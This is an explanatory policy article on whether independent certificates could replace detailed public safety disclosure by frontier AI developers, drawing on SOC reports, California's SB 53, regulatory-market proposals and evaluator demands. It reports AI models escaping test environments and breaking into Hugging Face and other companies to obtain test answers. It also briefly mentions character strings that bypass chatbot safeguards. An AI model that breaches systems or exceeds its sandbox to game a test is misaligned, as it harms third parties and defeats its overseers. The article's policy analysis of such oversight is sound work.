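# Third-party attestation as a substitute for detailed safety disclosure by AI developers

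## Attestation and disclosure explained

In third-party attestation, an independent body examines a company and signs a statement that a claim by the company is true or that the company meets a published set of requirements. In AI policy, it has come up as a possible alternative to detailed disclosure, in which a developer publishes its safety practices, test methods, results and reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to check them. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models already publish a fair amount about safety, partly by choice and partly because a 2025 California law requires it, but they withhold some information to protect trade secrets or because an attacker could use it. Lawmakers have begun to provide for outside certifiers, such as the "independent verification organizations" in California's SB 813 and the federal FRONTIER Act bill. People disagree about how much disclosure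 attestation could replace.

Suppose a developer announces that it protects its model weights against theft by criminal groups. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, so anyone who copies them more or less has the model. If the developer backs the claim with a detailed report, readers might learn which attackers it had in mind, how many employees can access the weights, what a hired team of hackers tried, how far they got, and which weaknesses remain. A security researcher could object that the hackers never tried to bribe anyone. If the developer shows a one-page certificate instead, readers learn who the certifier is, which public requirements it applied, which systems and dates it looked at, and that the developer passed. They cannot tell whether the developer passed comfortably or barely, and the researcher can raise bribery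 only as a complaint about the requirements.

The certificate does show that someone outside the company looked. A developer's report, however long, is still the developer's own account, and most readers cannot check whether the hackers got no further than the developer claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, describes this as companies "checking their own homework". It adds that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

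### Attestation, audit, certification and accreditation

The international vocabulary for this field, ISO/IEC 17000, defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has shown that specified requirements are met. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the 2020 wording. Electropedia's *attestation* (2013) has an older version in which the decision follows a review. Both entries include a note that the statement does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee. A customer who relied on a certificate and was then harmed by a theft of the model's weights would need another basis for a claim.

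ISO defines attestation broadly enough to include a company's declaration about itself. The argument about AI developers concerns statements by outsiders, which is closer to how accountants use the term. Under *AT Section 101*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees American audit firms, the accountant reports on subject matter, or an assertion about it, that is another party's responsibility. For example, a developer would make a claim about its model weights, and the accountant would sign a report on that claim.

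An audit is the examination that comes before any such statement. In its guide to the subject, NIST, the American standards institute, classes certification and accreditation as attestation but lists audits separately. An audit need not end in a pass or a fail. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to non-public information so they can verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their practices against relevant standards. The auditors' final report would include reasoning and recommendations.

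IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) describes certification as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". IAF was an international accreditation body until January 2026, and one example it gives is certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. A certificate shows that its holder met a published set of requirements, and it is usually valid for a fixed period. Accreditation applies the same idea to the certifier. Standards Portal's *Conformity assessment approaches* defines it as third-party attestation that a body is competent to assess others. The reader of a certificate therefore relies on the certifier's judgment of the developer and on somebody's judgment of the certifier.

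### How much assurance, and for what period

Two attestations can look alike but rest on very different amounts of work. American accountants distinguish an examination from a review. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026) explains the difference on behalf of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes the standards. In an examination, the accountant seeks reasonable assurance that the subject matter, measured against the criteria, is free from material misstatement. An auditor needs the same level of assurance to give an opinion on a company's accounts. In a review, the accountant seeks limited assurance about whether the subject matter needs any material change to fit the criteria.

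A review uses the same kinds of evidence as an examination but requires less of it. Reviewers mostly ask questions and run analytical procedures, such as comparing figures with expected values, though questions alone are not enough. Under changes the AICPA proposed in February 2026, a reviewer would not have to obtain evidence that the company's information is accurate and complete. For the model weights, a reviewer might interview the head of security and scan the access statistics for anything unusual, while an examiner would also check that the access logs were complete and test some of the controls.

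GAO's *Standards for Attestation Engagements and Reviews of Financial Statements*, which apply to American government audits, warn that auditors in a review do too little work to develop findings or offer recommendations. An agreed-upon procedures engagement is even more limited, because the accountant carries out a set of agreed steps and gives no opinion or conclusion. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) explains that the AICPA's standards count examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures as attestation engagements, so "independently attested" means little unless the reader knows which service the developer bought. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, numbered 1 to 4, to draw similar distinctions among AI audits.

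The period an attestation covers also matters. An assessor can check that a control exists on one day, or that it worked over several months. The one-day check is cheaper, but a company can prepare for it. Even the longer check covers only the past, and AI systems change quickly. Brundage and colleagues think an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once their key assumptions no longer hold.

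### The accountants' model: SOC 2 and SOC 3

Accountants have combined these choices in a family of reports on service companies. A business that hands its payroll or customer data to an outside provider remains responsible for the risk and wants some assurance about the provider's controls. The AICPA created its SOC reports (originally Service Organization Control, now System and Organization Controls) to provide that assurance. Bourke (2016), in *Explaining the 3 faces of SOC*, attributes much of the demand to cloud computing. SOC 1 covers controls that are relevant to financial reporting. SOC 2 and SOC 3 cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so they are the closer analogue for a claim about model weights.

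Suppose the developer requires two employees to approve any copy of the weights. In a SOC 2 Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the company's description of its system and on the design of its controls as of a specified date. Here, the auditor might conclude that the two-person rule exists and would work if people followed it. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a specified period. The auditor might pull forty copy requests from the past six months and find that three had only one approval. An auditor assessing only the rule's design would have no reason to check those requests.

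Those three lapses would appear in the Type 2 report. According to *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a table built on the AICPA's criteria, such a report contains the company's description of its system, management's written assertion about the description and the controls, the auditor's opinion on the same matters, and a description of the auditor's tests and their results. The auditor uses the AICPA's general criteria to judge whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met its service commitments and system requirements, so the company partly sets the standard it is judged by. Management may also choose to exclude, or "carve out", a subcontractor's services. This could be a large omission for a developer that keeps its weights in a rented data center.

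Use of a SOC 2 report is restricted to the company itself and to parties who know enough about the system, such as customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators. The restriction exists because readers can't make sense of the test results without knowing how the system interacts with customers and subcontractors and which risks threaten it. Another reason is presumably secrecy, since a list of failed controls could help an attacker.

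SOC 3 is the public version, which anyone may read and share. It covers the same subjects as SOC 2, but Bourke notes that it describes the system in less detail and leaves out the auditor's tests and results. The AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 3® Report* (2023) consists of management's assertion, the boundaries of the system, the main service commitments and system requirements, and the auditor's report. If the auditor considered the three missing approvals too minor to affect the opinion, the public would never hear of them. A company with a SOC report from the past year may also put an approved logo on its website.

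SOC 3 is a precedent for replacing disclosure with a certificate, but only for the general public. The customers who carry most of the risk can receive the detailed SOC 2 report. Many of the people at risk from frontier AI are not customers of any AI developer, so under the same arrangement they would get only a short public report like SOC 3.

The arrangement also depends on auditors doing the work. The AICPA says in *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous allegations about the business practices of a compliance vendor that offers SOC services, and that it will act against members who departed from professional standards. It can refer unlicensed firms to state boards. Accountants are nonetheless extending the model to AI. The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are piloting an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, and the Journal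 of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

### What AI developers publish

An AI developer's detailed disclosures are spread over several documents. A safety framework sets out how the developer will identify and limit severe risks from its models. A system card, published when a model is released, describes the model's capabilities, the tests run on it and their results. A risk report is a written argument, with evidence, about how much risk the developer's models pose. An incident report describes something that went wrong. For example, the policy for securing model weights would be in the framework, an estimate of the danger of theft would be in the risk report, and an account of any break-in would be in an incident report.

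California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made part of this compulsory. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, obliges them to publish a safety framework and to comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things:

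- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the mitigations that follow;
- the use of third parties to assess those risks and mitigations;
- the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights;
- the response to critical safety incidents;
- the management of risks from the developer's internal use of its own models.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

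A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarize the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Because the statute requires only summaries, a developer could comply while giving much less detail than an outsider would need to check the work.

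Developers give other information only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovery, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the public gets an anonymized annual summary from 2027. The definition of an incident is narrow in places. For example, theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a criminal group copied the weights, the developer might have nothing to report under that heading.

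Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Much of the evidence for a claim about protecting model weights could plausibly be redacted on cybersecurity grounds. The redaction clause does not require anyone outside the company to review the removed passages.

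SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The Attorney General can bring civil actions for violations, with penalties of up to $1 million each, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet opposition concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the remaining approach as one in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. They also think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

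### Replacing, adding and vouching

People who argue over attestation and disclosure are often answering different questions. One is whether a certificate can replace disclosure, so that the developer publishes the certificate and drops some or all of the detailed report. Whether that is acceptable depends on what readers use the details for. If they only want to know whether to trust the developer, a certificate from a good certifier might be enough. If they want to find mistakes in the tests, compare developers, or judge whether the code's requirements are the right ones, a pass won't help them much.

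A certificate can also add to disclosure. The developer publishes as much as before, and an assessor confirms that the published account is true. The audits that California dropped from SB 53 would have worked roughly like this, alongside the published frameworks. Readers lose no information, so objections must rest on other grounds, such as cost or the risk that a weak check makes people less watchful.

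An assessor can also vouch for what the developer withholds. The developer publishes a redacted report, and an assessor who has read the full text states that the redactions are justified and that the hidden evidence supports the published conclusions. SB 53 leaves room for this, since developers currently justify their own redactions. Readers would still have to trust the assessor about the redacted parts, but they could read the rest.

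An argument for third-party attestation can support one use of it but not another. Thieves could exploit a detailed account of how a developer guards its model weights, which is a good reason to let a third party vouch for that account instead of publishing it. That reason does not apply to the developer's description of who decides whether to release a model, because a thief could hardly use it. The worry that developers grade their own work supports an outside check on what they publish, but does not imply that they should publish less.

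## The case for replacing detailed disclosure with a certificate

A developer could make a respectable case for publishing a certificate instead of detailed safety reports. The details can help attackers and rivals, and most readers can't interpret them. A shared code would let people compare developers. A certifier can look at evidence that no company would publish, and it can change its methods faster than a legislature can change a law. Most of these arguments come from people who want government-licensed private bodies to check AI developers. None of these people asks developers to publish less, so the case for replacement relies on arguments made for another purpose, and some of them support it poorly.

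### What a certifier could offer readers

Secrecy matters most in red teaming, where testers act as attackers and try to get a model to do something harmful. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) mention the technique of training a model to write strings of apparently meaningless characters that bypass a chatbot's safeguards when added to a question. If a developer published a working string, anyone could use it, but without the string outsiders would have little to test. A certifier could try the string privately and confirm that the developer had fixed the problem.

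Developers may also worry that disclosure would help their rivals. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers could learn from each other's data and safety practices, but that sharing this information directly could lead to an antitrust investigation. They might also withhold it from a government agency that could use it against them. He thinks companies would trust a neutral private body more, and notes that one such body, the Frontier Model Forum, already helps developers share information. A developer might therefore show a certifier things it would show nobody else. But a competitor could learn something from almost any honest account of a developer's methods, so the worry about rivals alone would justify withholding nearly everything. SB 53 addresses this worry by allowing redactions while requiring developers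 to publish the rest.

Even complete test results can mislead people who don't know how to read them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a 2026 position piece from a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, repeats a point from OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations, that what a model can do depends on its "harness", meaning the tools, memory and budget the evaluator provides. If one developer gives its model specialist software and a hundred attempts at a hacking task, and another allows a single attempt with no tools, a reader who sees only the scores might rank the two models in the wrong order. A certifier could test both models under the same conditions. But some readers can follow the details, including security researchers and engineers at rival companies, and everyone else benefits when they find a mistake.

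In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, complain that the public has no independent way to tell a company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. Each developer decides what counts as passing its own tests. A common code would fix that, but excellent and mediocre developers could still earn the same pass.

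Competition among certifiers also makes certified companies harder to compare. Ball wants each private certifier to publish its own technical standards, and he imagines some specializing in startups or open-weight models. Hadfield and Clark sketch a market with seven regulators of facial recognition. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system's output, and one convenes human panels, similar to juries, to judge whether the results are fair. Two companies in that market could both be certified after quite different examinations. Anyone comparing them would need to know what each regulator did, and that information is a kind of detailed disclosure.

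The argument from access to evidence is stronger. Freedman and Hadfield base it on two disclosures from July 2026. OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies unnoticed months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The public learned of these incidents only because the companies chose to announce them.

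No publication rule could have made Anthropic report break-ins it didn't know about. A certifier with access to the test logs might have found them, though Anthropic's own staff had missed them with full access, and a yearly visit could easily have come too late. A certifier could therefore add a check that publication can't provide. But Freedman and Hadfield complain that the public hears too little, and they would be unlikely to accept a certificate that gave it less information.

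Ball emphasizes how quickly AI changes. Several laws and bills apply only to models above some technical threshold, and he thinks many of these thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which developers trained to work through problems at length, even though they were plainly at the frontier. Developers also change their models' weights almost weekly. Fathom (2026) praises the federal FRONTIER Act bill for setting a single standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, without prescribing one test method. Competing verifiers could then improve their methods as the science changes.

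Private certifiers may be quicker than Congress, but they aren't the only alternative to it. Hadfield and Clark describe how a government-authorized standards body quickly turned China's 2023 rules on generative AI into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. They add that nobody yet knows how these tests will affect the quality and cost of the systems, and that Chinese officials can intervene in companies in ways Western governments can't. The need for speed doesn't justify secrecy, because a certifier that revised its tests every month could also publish the results every month. It would probably need to publish at least the revisions, so that readers could tell whether a pass in March meant the same thing as a pass in September.

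### The regulatory-markets proposal

Hadfield and Jack Clark developed the most detailed plan for private certifiers. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the plan would regulate. They released the first version in December 2019, and a law journal published the latest in 2026. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) already contains the main parts: governments license private regulators, those regulators compete to sell their services, and the companies they oversee have to buy them.

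Hadfield and Clark want to solve two problems at once. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that legislators and agencies struggle to turn broad aims into technical requirements. Governments tend to hand the job to industry standards bodies, which leads to the second problem, the democratic deficit, in which engineers whom voters never chose decide how much unfairness or risk is acceptable. Their example is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, which tells a company to set its own AI policy and objectives and leaves the technical detail to the company. The public can't easily read such standards either. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them and had to agree not to share the copies.

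In their plan, the government first chooses an outcome, which could be a number or a principle. For self-driving cars, it might be a maximum accident rate. Their worked example for frontier AI concerns biological weapons. The government would announce that, from a certain date, every developer of a frontier model must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming company. It would also appoint experts to grant the licenses. To get one, a company would have to show that its work justifies high confidence in a model's safety, even against the best available attempts to make it help terrorists produce dangerous toxins. The experts would decide what "high confidence" means and could add more specific requirements as they learned.

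Developers would then choose among the licensed private regulators, comparing prices and efficiency, and could switch between them. Hadfield and Clark don't expect these regulators to compete over how much safety they deliver, because each must achieve the government's outcome to keep its license. Each private regulator would write requirements for its clients, check compliance and collect fines, and might also invent new tools. A regulator of self-driving cars, for example, could demand data from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot behavior that makes accidents more likely. Hadfield and Clark hope a market for such tools would attract investors, as well as engineers who would never work for a government agency.

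Finally, the government would oversee the regulators. It could measure the accident rate among a regulator's clients, or try to hack systems the regulator had approved, and suspend or revoke the regulator's license if the results were poor. This seems workable for cars, which crash often enough to produce statistics, but a government can't wait for biological attacks to find out whether a regulator is doing its job. The expert group would have to judge the quality of the red teaming directly, which would require much of the expertise that governments are assumed to lack.

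Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still need their own technical staff and robust funding, and they cite the underfunded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as a warning. They also concede that competition among regulators might fail if only two or three companies build a given type of AI, because there would be too few clients to support several regulators. Frontier AI has only a few more developers than that.

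### How Fathom's and Ball's plans differ

Ball, who was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal, credits Hadfield and Clark as one of his main sources, but his version makes participation voluntary. A government commission would license several private bodies, and each would publish standards and audit the developers it certifies against them once a year. To attract developers, Ball proposes a safe harbor from tort law, the part of the law that lets people sue for injury or loss. Nobody could sue a certified developer over harm that a user caused by misusing its model. He compares this with the treatment of telephone companies, which fraud victims can't sue merely because the fraudster used a phone.

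A developer loses the safe harbor by behaving recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the safe harbor never covers harm from the developer's own use of its models. Under Ball's rules, Hugging Face could presumably still have sued OpenAI over the July break-in, because OpenAI was running the models itself.

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* credits Fathom with turning Ball's idea into model legislation. In an early, undated statement, Fathom proposed that developers who voluntarily obtained certification should get an affirmative defense in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. Unlike Ball, Fathom did not limit this protection to misuse by customers. It has since moved closer to Hadfield and Clark, whose plan requires developers to join and so doesn't need a liability shield to attract them. Fathom now holds that verification should be compulsory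 for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Lawmakers are similarly divided. Senator McNerney's office describes California's SB 813 as a voluntary framework, while the FRONTIER Act bill would compel the largest developers to hire an IVO.

The penalties for developers also differ between the plans. In Hadfield and Clark's market, a private regulator can fine its clients. In Ball's plan and Fathom's early plan, the certifier's main penalty is to withdraw the certificate, which also removes the developer's legal protection. A certifier that does this loses a paying client, an objection Scholl raises to Fathom's plan in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*.

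Ball tries to discourage lenient certifiers with a collective punishment. Suppose two developers choose the most lenient certifier on the market, and a model from one of them causes a major harm after poor oversight. The commission can revoke the certifier's license, and then the other developer loses its protection too. Each developer therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier that is lenient with its other clients. But a developer can act on that reason only if it can find out how strictly the certifier treats those clients, and their certificates don't show this. The commission might also hesitate to strip several large companies of protection because of one company's failure.

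Fathom, Hadfield and Clark say surprisingly little about what the public would see. Fathom has described certification as a "gold standard" seal of approval. It also wants IVOs to test the models with their own tools, as well as confirm that developers are doing what they claim, so the seal would stand for a good deal of work that most people would never see. Hadfield and Clark don't settle what a private regulator must publish. They regret how little the public can see of how companies' AI systems work and suggest that independent red teaming could help, but they worry that extra layers of private regulation could make the arrangement more opaque.

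Ball is the most explicit about public disclosure. He says a system for governing frontier AI should encourage developers to tell the public about their models' characteristics, evaluations and risks, and about how they manage those risks. A certifier in his system could refuse a certificate to a developer that published too little. His safe harbor might reduce public information in one respect, because he wants fewer lawsuits, and lawsuits can bring internal documents to light. The loss might be small, since most tort cases, as he notes, are dismissed or settled before a court establishes the facts.

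Hadfield, Clark, Ball and Fathom all want to add verification, but none of them proposes a certificate as a substitute for publication. Fathom comes closest, because its seal is meant for people who will never read a safety report. A developer that wanted to stop publishing could quote all of them on the weaknesses of self-reporting, but it would have to make its own argument that a certificate can replace publication.

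### Electrical goods and nuclear plants

People who buy a lamp already accept a safety mark in place of a test report. James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company, describe the origin of one such mark in The Korea Times. In 1894, when electrical fires were destroying buildings and manufacturers insisted that their products were safe, an insurance investigator opened the Chicago testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Its mark came to be relied on by fire insurers, who had good reason to want strict testing because they paid for fire damage.

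The Malackowskis tell the story to show that a profession of independent testers can grow up around a new technology. The mark probably made buildings safer, since a manufacturer that failed the tests had a reason to fix its product. But wiring codes, materials and firefighting also improved over the following decades, and the founding story isn't enough to separate their effects from the laboratory's.

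AI certifiers would start without insurers. Freedman and Hadfield say that insurers have no trusted third-party basis for evaluating catastrophic AI risk, and expect independent verification to make a market for insuring it possible. In Chicago, insurers already had fire losses to worry about before the laboratory opened. For catastrophic AI risk, the certificate would have to come first, and for some time nobody with money at stake would be checking its quality. Fires were also common enough to expose a careless tester, whereas an AI certifier could be careless for years before a catastrophe revealed it. Finally, a lamp in a shop is more or less the same as the one that passed the test, but a model's behavior depends on the tools its users connect to it, and its developer may change the weights the following week.

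The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a better precedent for keeping findings secret. American utilities founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, to inspect their plants and press for improvements. INPO rates each plant but shares the ratings only with the utilities' chief executives and the industry's insurer, which can take them into account when it sets premiums. Confidentiality may well make the inspections franker, since plant managers can admit weaknesses without publicity, and the ratings still reach people who can act on them.

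Unplanned reactor shutdowns in the United States became much rarer over the following two decades, as one would expect if INPO's inspections worked. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. The trend is therefore decent evidence for the system as a whole, but weaker evidence for confidential ratings.

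Utilities had reasons to cooperate that apply less well to AI developers. Most were regional monopolies at the time, so they could share embarrassing lessons without losing customers to each other. They also knew that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant. A catastrophe might also hurt all AI developers, but they compete for the same customers.

INPO keeps its ratings secret, but there is also a large public record on nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every plant, stations inspectors there, publishes inspection reports and can order a reactor to shut down. No American regulator licenses frontier models or keeps inspectors at the companies that build them, and much of what the public knows about the models' safety comes from the developers' own reports. If a developer replaced those reports with a confidential rating, the public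 would have no government inspection reports to read instead.

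## The case for keeping detailed disclosure public

Most supporters of detailed public disclosure also want outside assessors. They object only to letting a developer publish less once it has passed an assessment. When the details are public, a member of the public may find a mistake that the assessor missed, and another developer may copy a practice that works. Critics can also challenge a company using its own stated reasons and check whether the assessor did a good job, while a certificate alone gives them very little information for doing either.

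### Finding mistakes and copying good practice

Even an honest and skilled assessor can miss a great deal, because nobody yet knows how to test AI systems well. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, explains that test results may mean little outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford and also spoke to NPR, thinks the problem gets worse as assessors move from a single model to the system around it, and then to several AI agents working together. According to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, there is also little agreement about which risks matter most or how they might arise.

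Assessing a general-purpose model properly takes experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, according to a center's guidelines for policymakers, summarized in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Few assessors could employ all of these experts, but any of them can read a public report and look for gaps. For example, hackers hired to test whether a developer's model weights can be stolen might not think of bribery. If the list of attacks they tried is published, someone who has investigated bribery at a bank might notice the omission in an afternoon.

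Readers can catch only the mistakes that a published report reveals. They might notice that the hackers testing a developer's security never tried bribery, but they couldn't tell that the developer had given the hackers an incomplete list of its servers, whereas an assessor with access to the company could. Outside readers and assessors therefore tend to catch different errors, which is a reason to have both.

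Researchers who have no contract with a developer also need published details for their own tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), commenting on California's draft report on AI policy, cited an academic paper arguing that rigorous independent evaluation requires information about how a developer trained and deployed its model. A contracted assessor can ask for that information, but other researchers depend on what the developer publishes.

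Developers can learn from each other's reports too. OpenAI's account of the July break-in at Hugging Face disclosed that the models had exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later searched its own records, and the timing suggests that it did so because of OpenAI's account, or at least learned from it what to look for. If a certifier had only suspended OpenAI's certificate, other developers would have known that something was wrong but not where to check. Private channels such as the Frontier Model Forum can pass on some of these lessons, but a startup or university laboratory outside them would have to wait for a public account.

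Detailed public disclosure also helps legislators. Ziosi and her colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy, and they say it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A legislature that wanted to require a particular safeguard could learn more from ten developers' accounts of how they tried it than from ten passing attestations, which would show only that developers can meet the current code.

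### Quoting a developer back to itself

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside assessors "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI announced four assessors, all of them research organizations that test AI models for safety risks: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Within a day, AI researchers were pointing out that the terms fell short of what Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) set out the differences:

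- OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.
- Apollo's team would work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI could withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and would choose which employees the team could speak to.
- Transluce could see only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved in advance.
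- Goodfire would have "deep access" to models and systems, which nobody defined.

METR had written in October that evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Readers could therefore compare Altman's pledge, METR's description of what a good assessment needs, and the terms OpenAI offered, since all three were published. Readers might reasonably distrust the article's tone because the parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses, but they can check the footnote and the terms themselves because both are public.

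A certificate would have stated, perhaps accurately, that an independent body had examined OpenAI and that OpenAI had passed. The certifier could also have checked whether the assessors' access met a minimum set in the code, but OpenAI would then have been held to that minimum rather than to Altman's more generous promise.

The critics in this case compared a promise with the terms that followed, which is easier than finding an error in a safety test, and they had no power to widen the assessors' access. But they publicized the gap between the promise and the terms before the assessments had produced any results, when OpenAI could still change the terms.

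In October, reporters tested a promise by Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said publicly that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Anthropic had to explain itself because of Amodei's statement, without which the story would have been about an ordinary contract negotiation.

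California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, so a reader who finds a broken commitment may have found a violation of the law. A developer can reduce its legal risk by committing to very little. A framework that promises "appropriate" security gives the Attorney General much less to enforce than one that promises two approvals for every copy of the weights. If a certificate replaced the framework, the developer would be bound by the code but no longer by any stricter promise of its own.

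### What evaluators asked for in September 2026

Assessors have asked for publication. On September 18, 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, released an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Days earlier, several AI executives had called for "embedded" evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside a developer. More than 100 people had signed one early version of the letter, and by October Jefferson Public Radio put the number above 200. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and employees of METR and Transluce, who have an interest in how developers treat assessors.

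The signatories want every frontier AI company to embed evaluators, on five conditions. Evaluators must keep full editorial control over their reports, and must disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. They can't be owned by a developer, have other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on what they find. The developer should embed several organizations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with its staff. Each should have the same access as the developer's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. The developer should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and their funding should be secure enough to survive a bad report.

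Under the remaining condition, which covers publication, evaluators should disclose their methods, their findings, the access they had and the terms they worked under. Developers should limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements and allow evaluators to release evidence as well as conclusions. Developers may remove material before publication, but only within a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. These exceptions are open to dispute. A developer could probably justify removing a description of how attackers reached its weights, but would have a harder time justifying the removal of the fact that they did.

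A pass-or-fail certificate fits these conditions badly, particularly the one about disagreement. If one assessor thinks a model's safeguards are adequate and another thinks they would fail against a determined attacker, the signatories want the public to hear from both, but a certifier would have to choose between them. The signatories also describe embedded evaluation as "a complement to, rather than a replacement for" wider oversight, including greater public transparency.

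One signatory is Andrew Freedman of Fathom, whose proposed seal of approval comes closer than most plans to a substitute for publication. Miles Brundage, lead author on the AI Assurance Levels proposal, also signed. Everyone signed in a personal capacity, so the letter doesn't commit their organizations, but it is now harder to cite either man in favor of less disclosure. The letter shows what many informed people consider the minimum for a credible assessment, but it contains no evidence that assessments on these terms make AI systems safer.

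### Judging the assessor

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants evaluators to share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of their work. She told Jefferson Public Radio that this would encourage more thorough reviews. Assessors who know that competitors will read their reports have a reason not to skip tests. This incentive matters more when the developer picks the assessor. The Federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators, says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select.

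The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what readers can learn from an assessor's account of its own work. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI, which had at first offered only two. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged in their report that these agents have much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Readers who know this will put less weight on findings that the agents produced and nobody checked by hand. Readers of a certificate would presumably have learned only that independent experts had investigated the incident.

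Published reports don't always include this kind of detail. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard format in which assessors would state their key claims, justify each one, and give context such as who they are and what access they had. Such a format seems necessary, since most of the regulations and safety frameworks the paper reviews give little guidance on how to report an evaluation.

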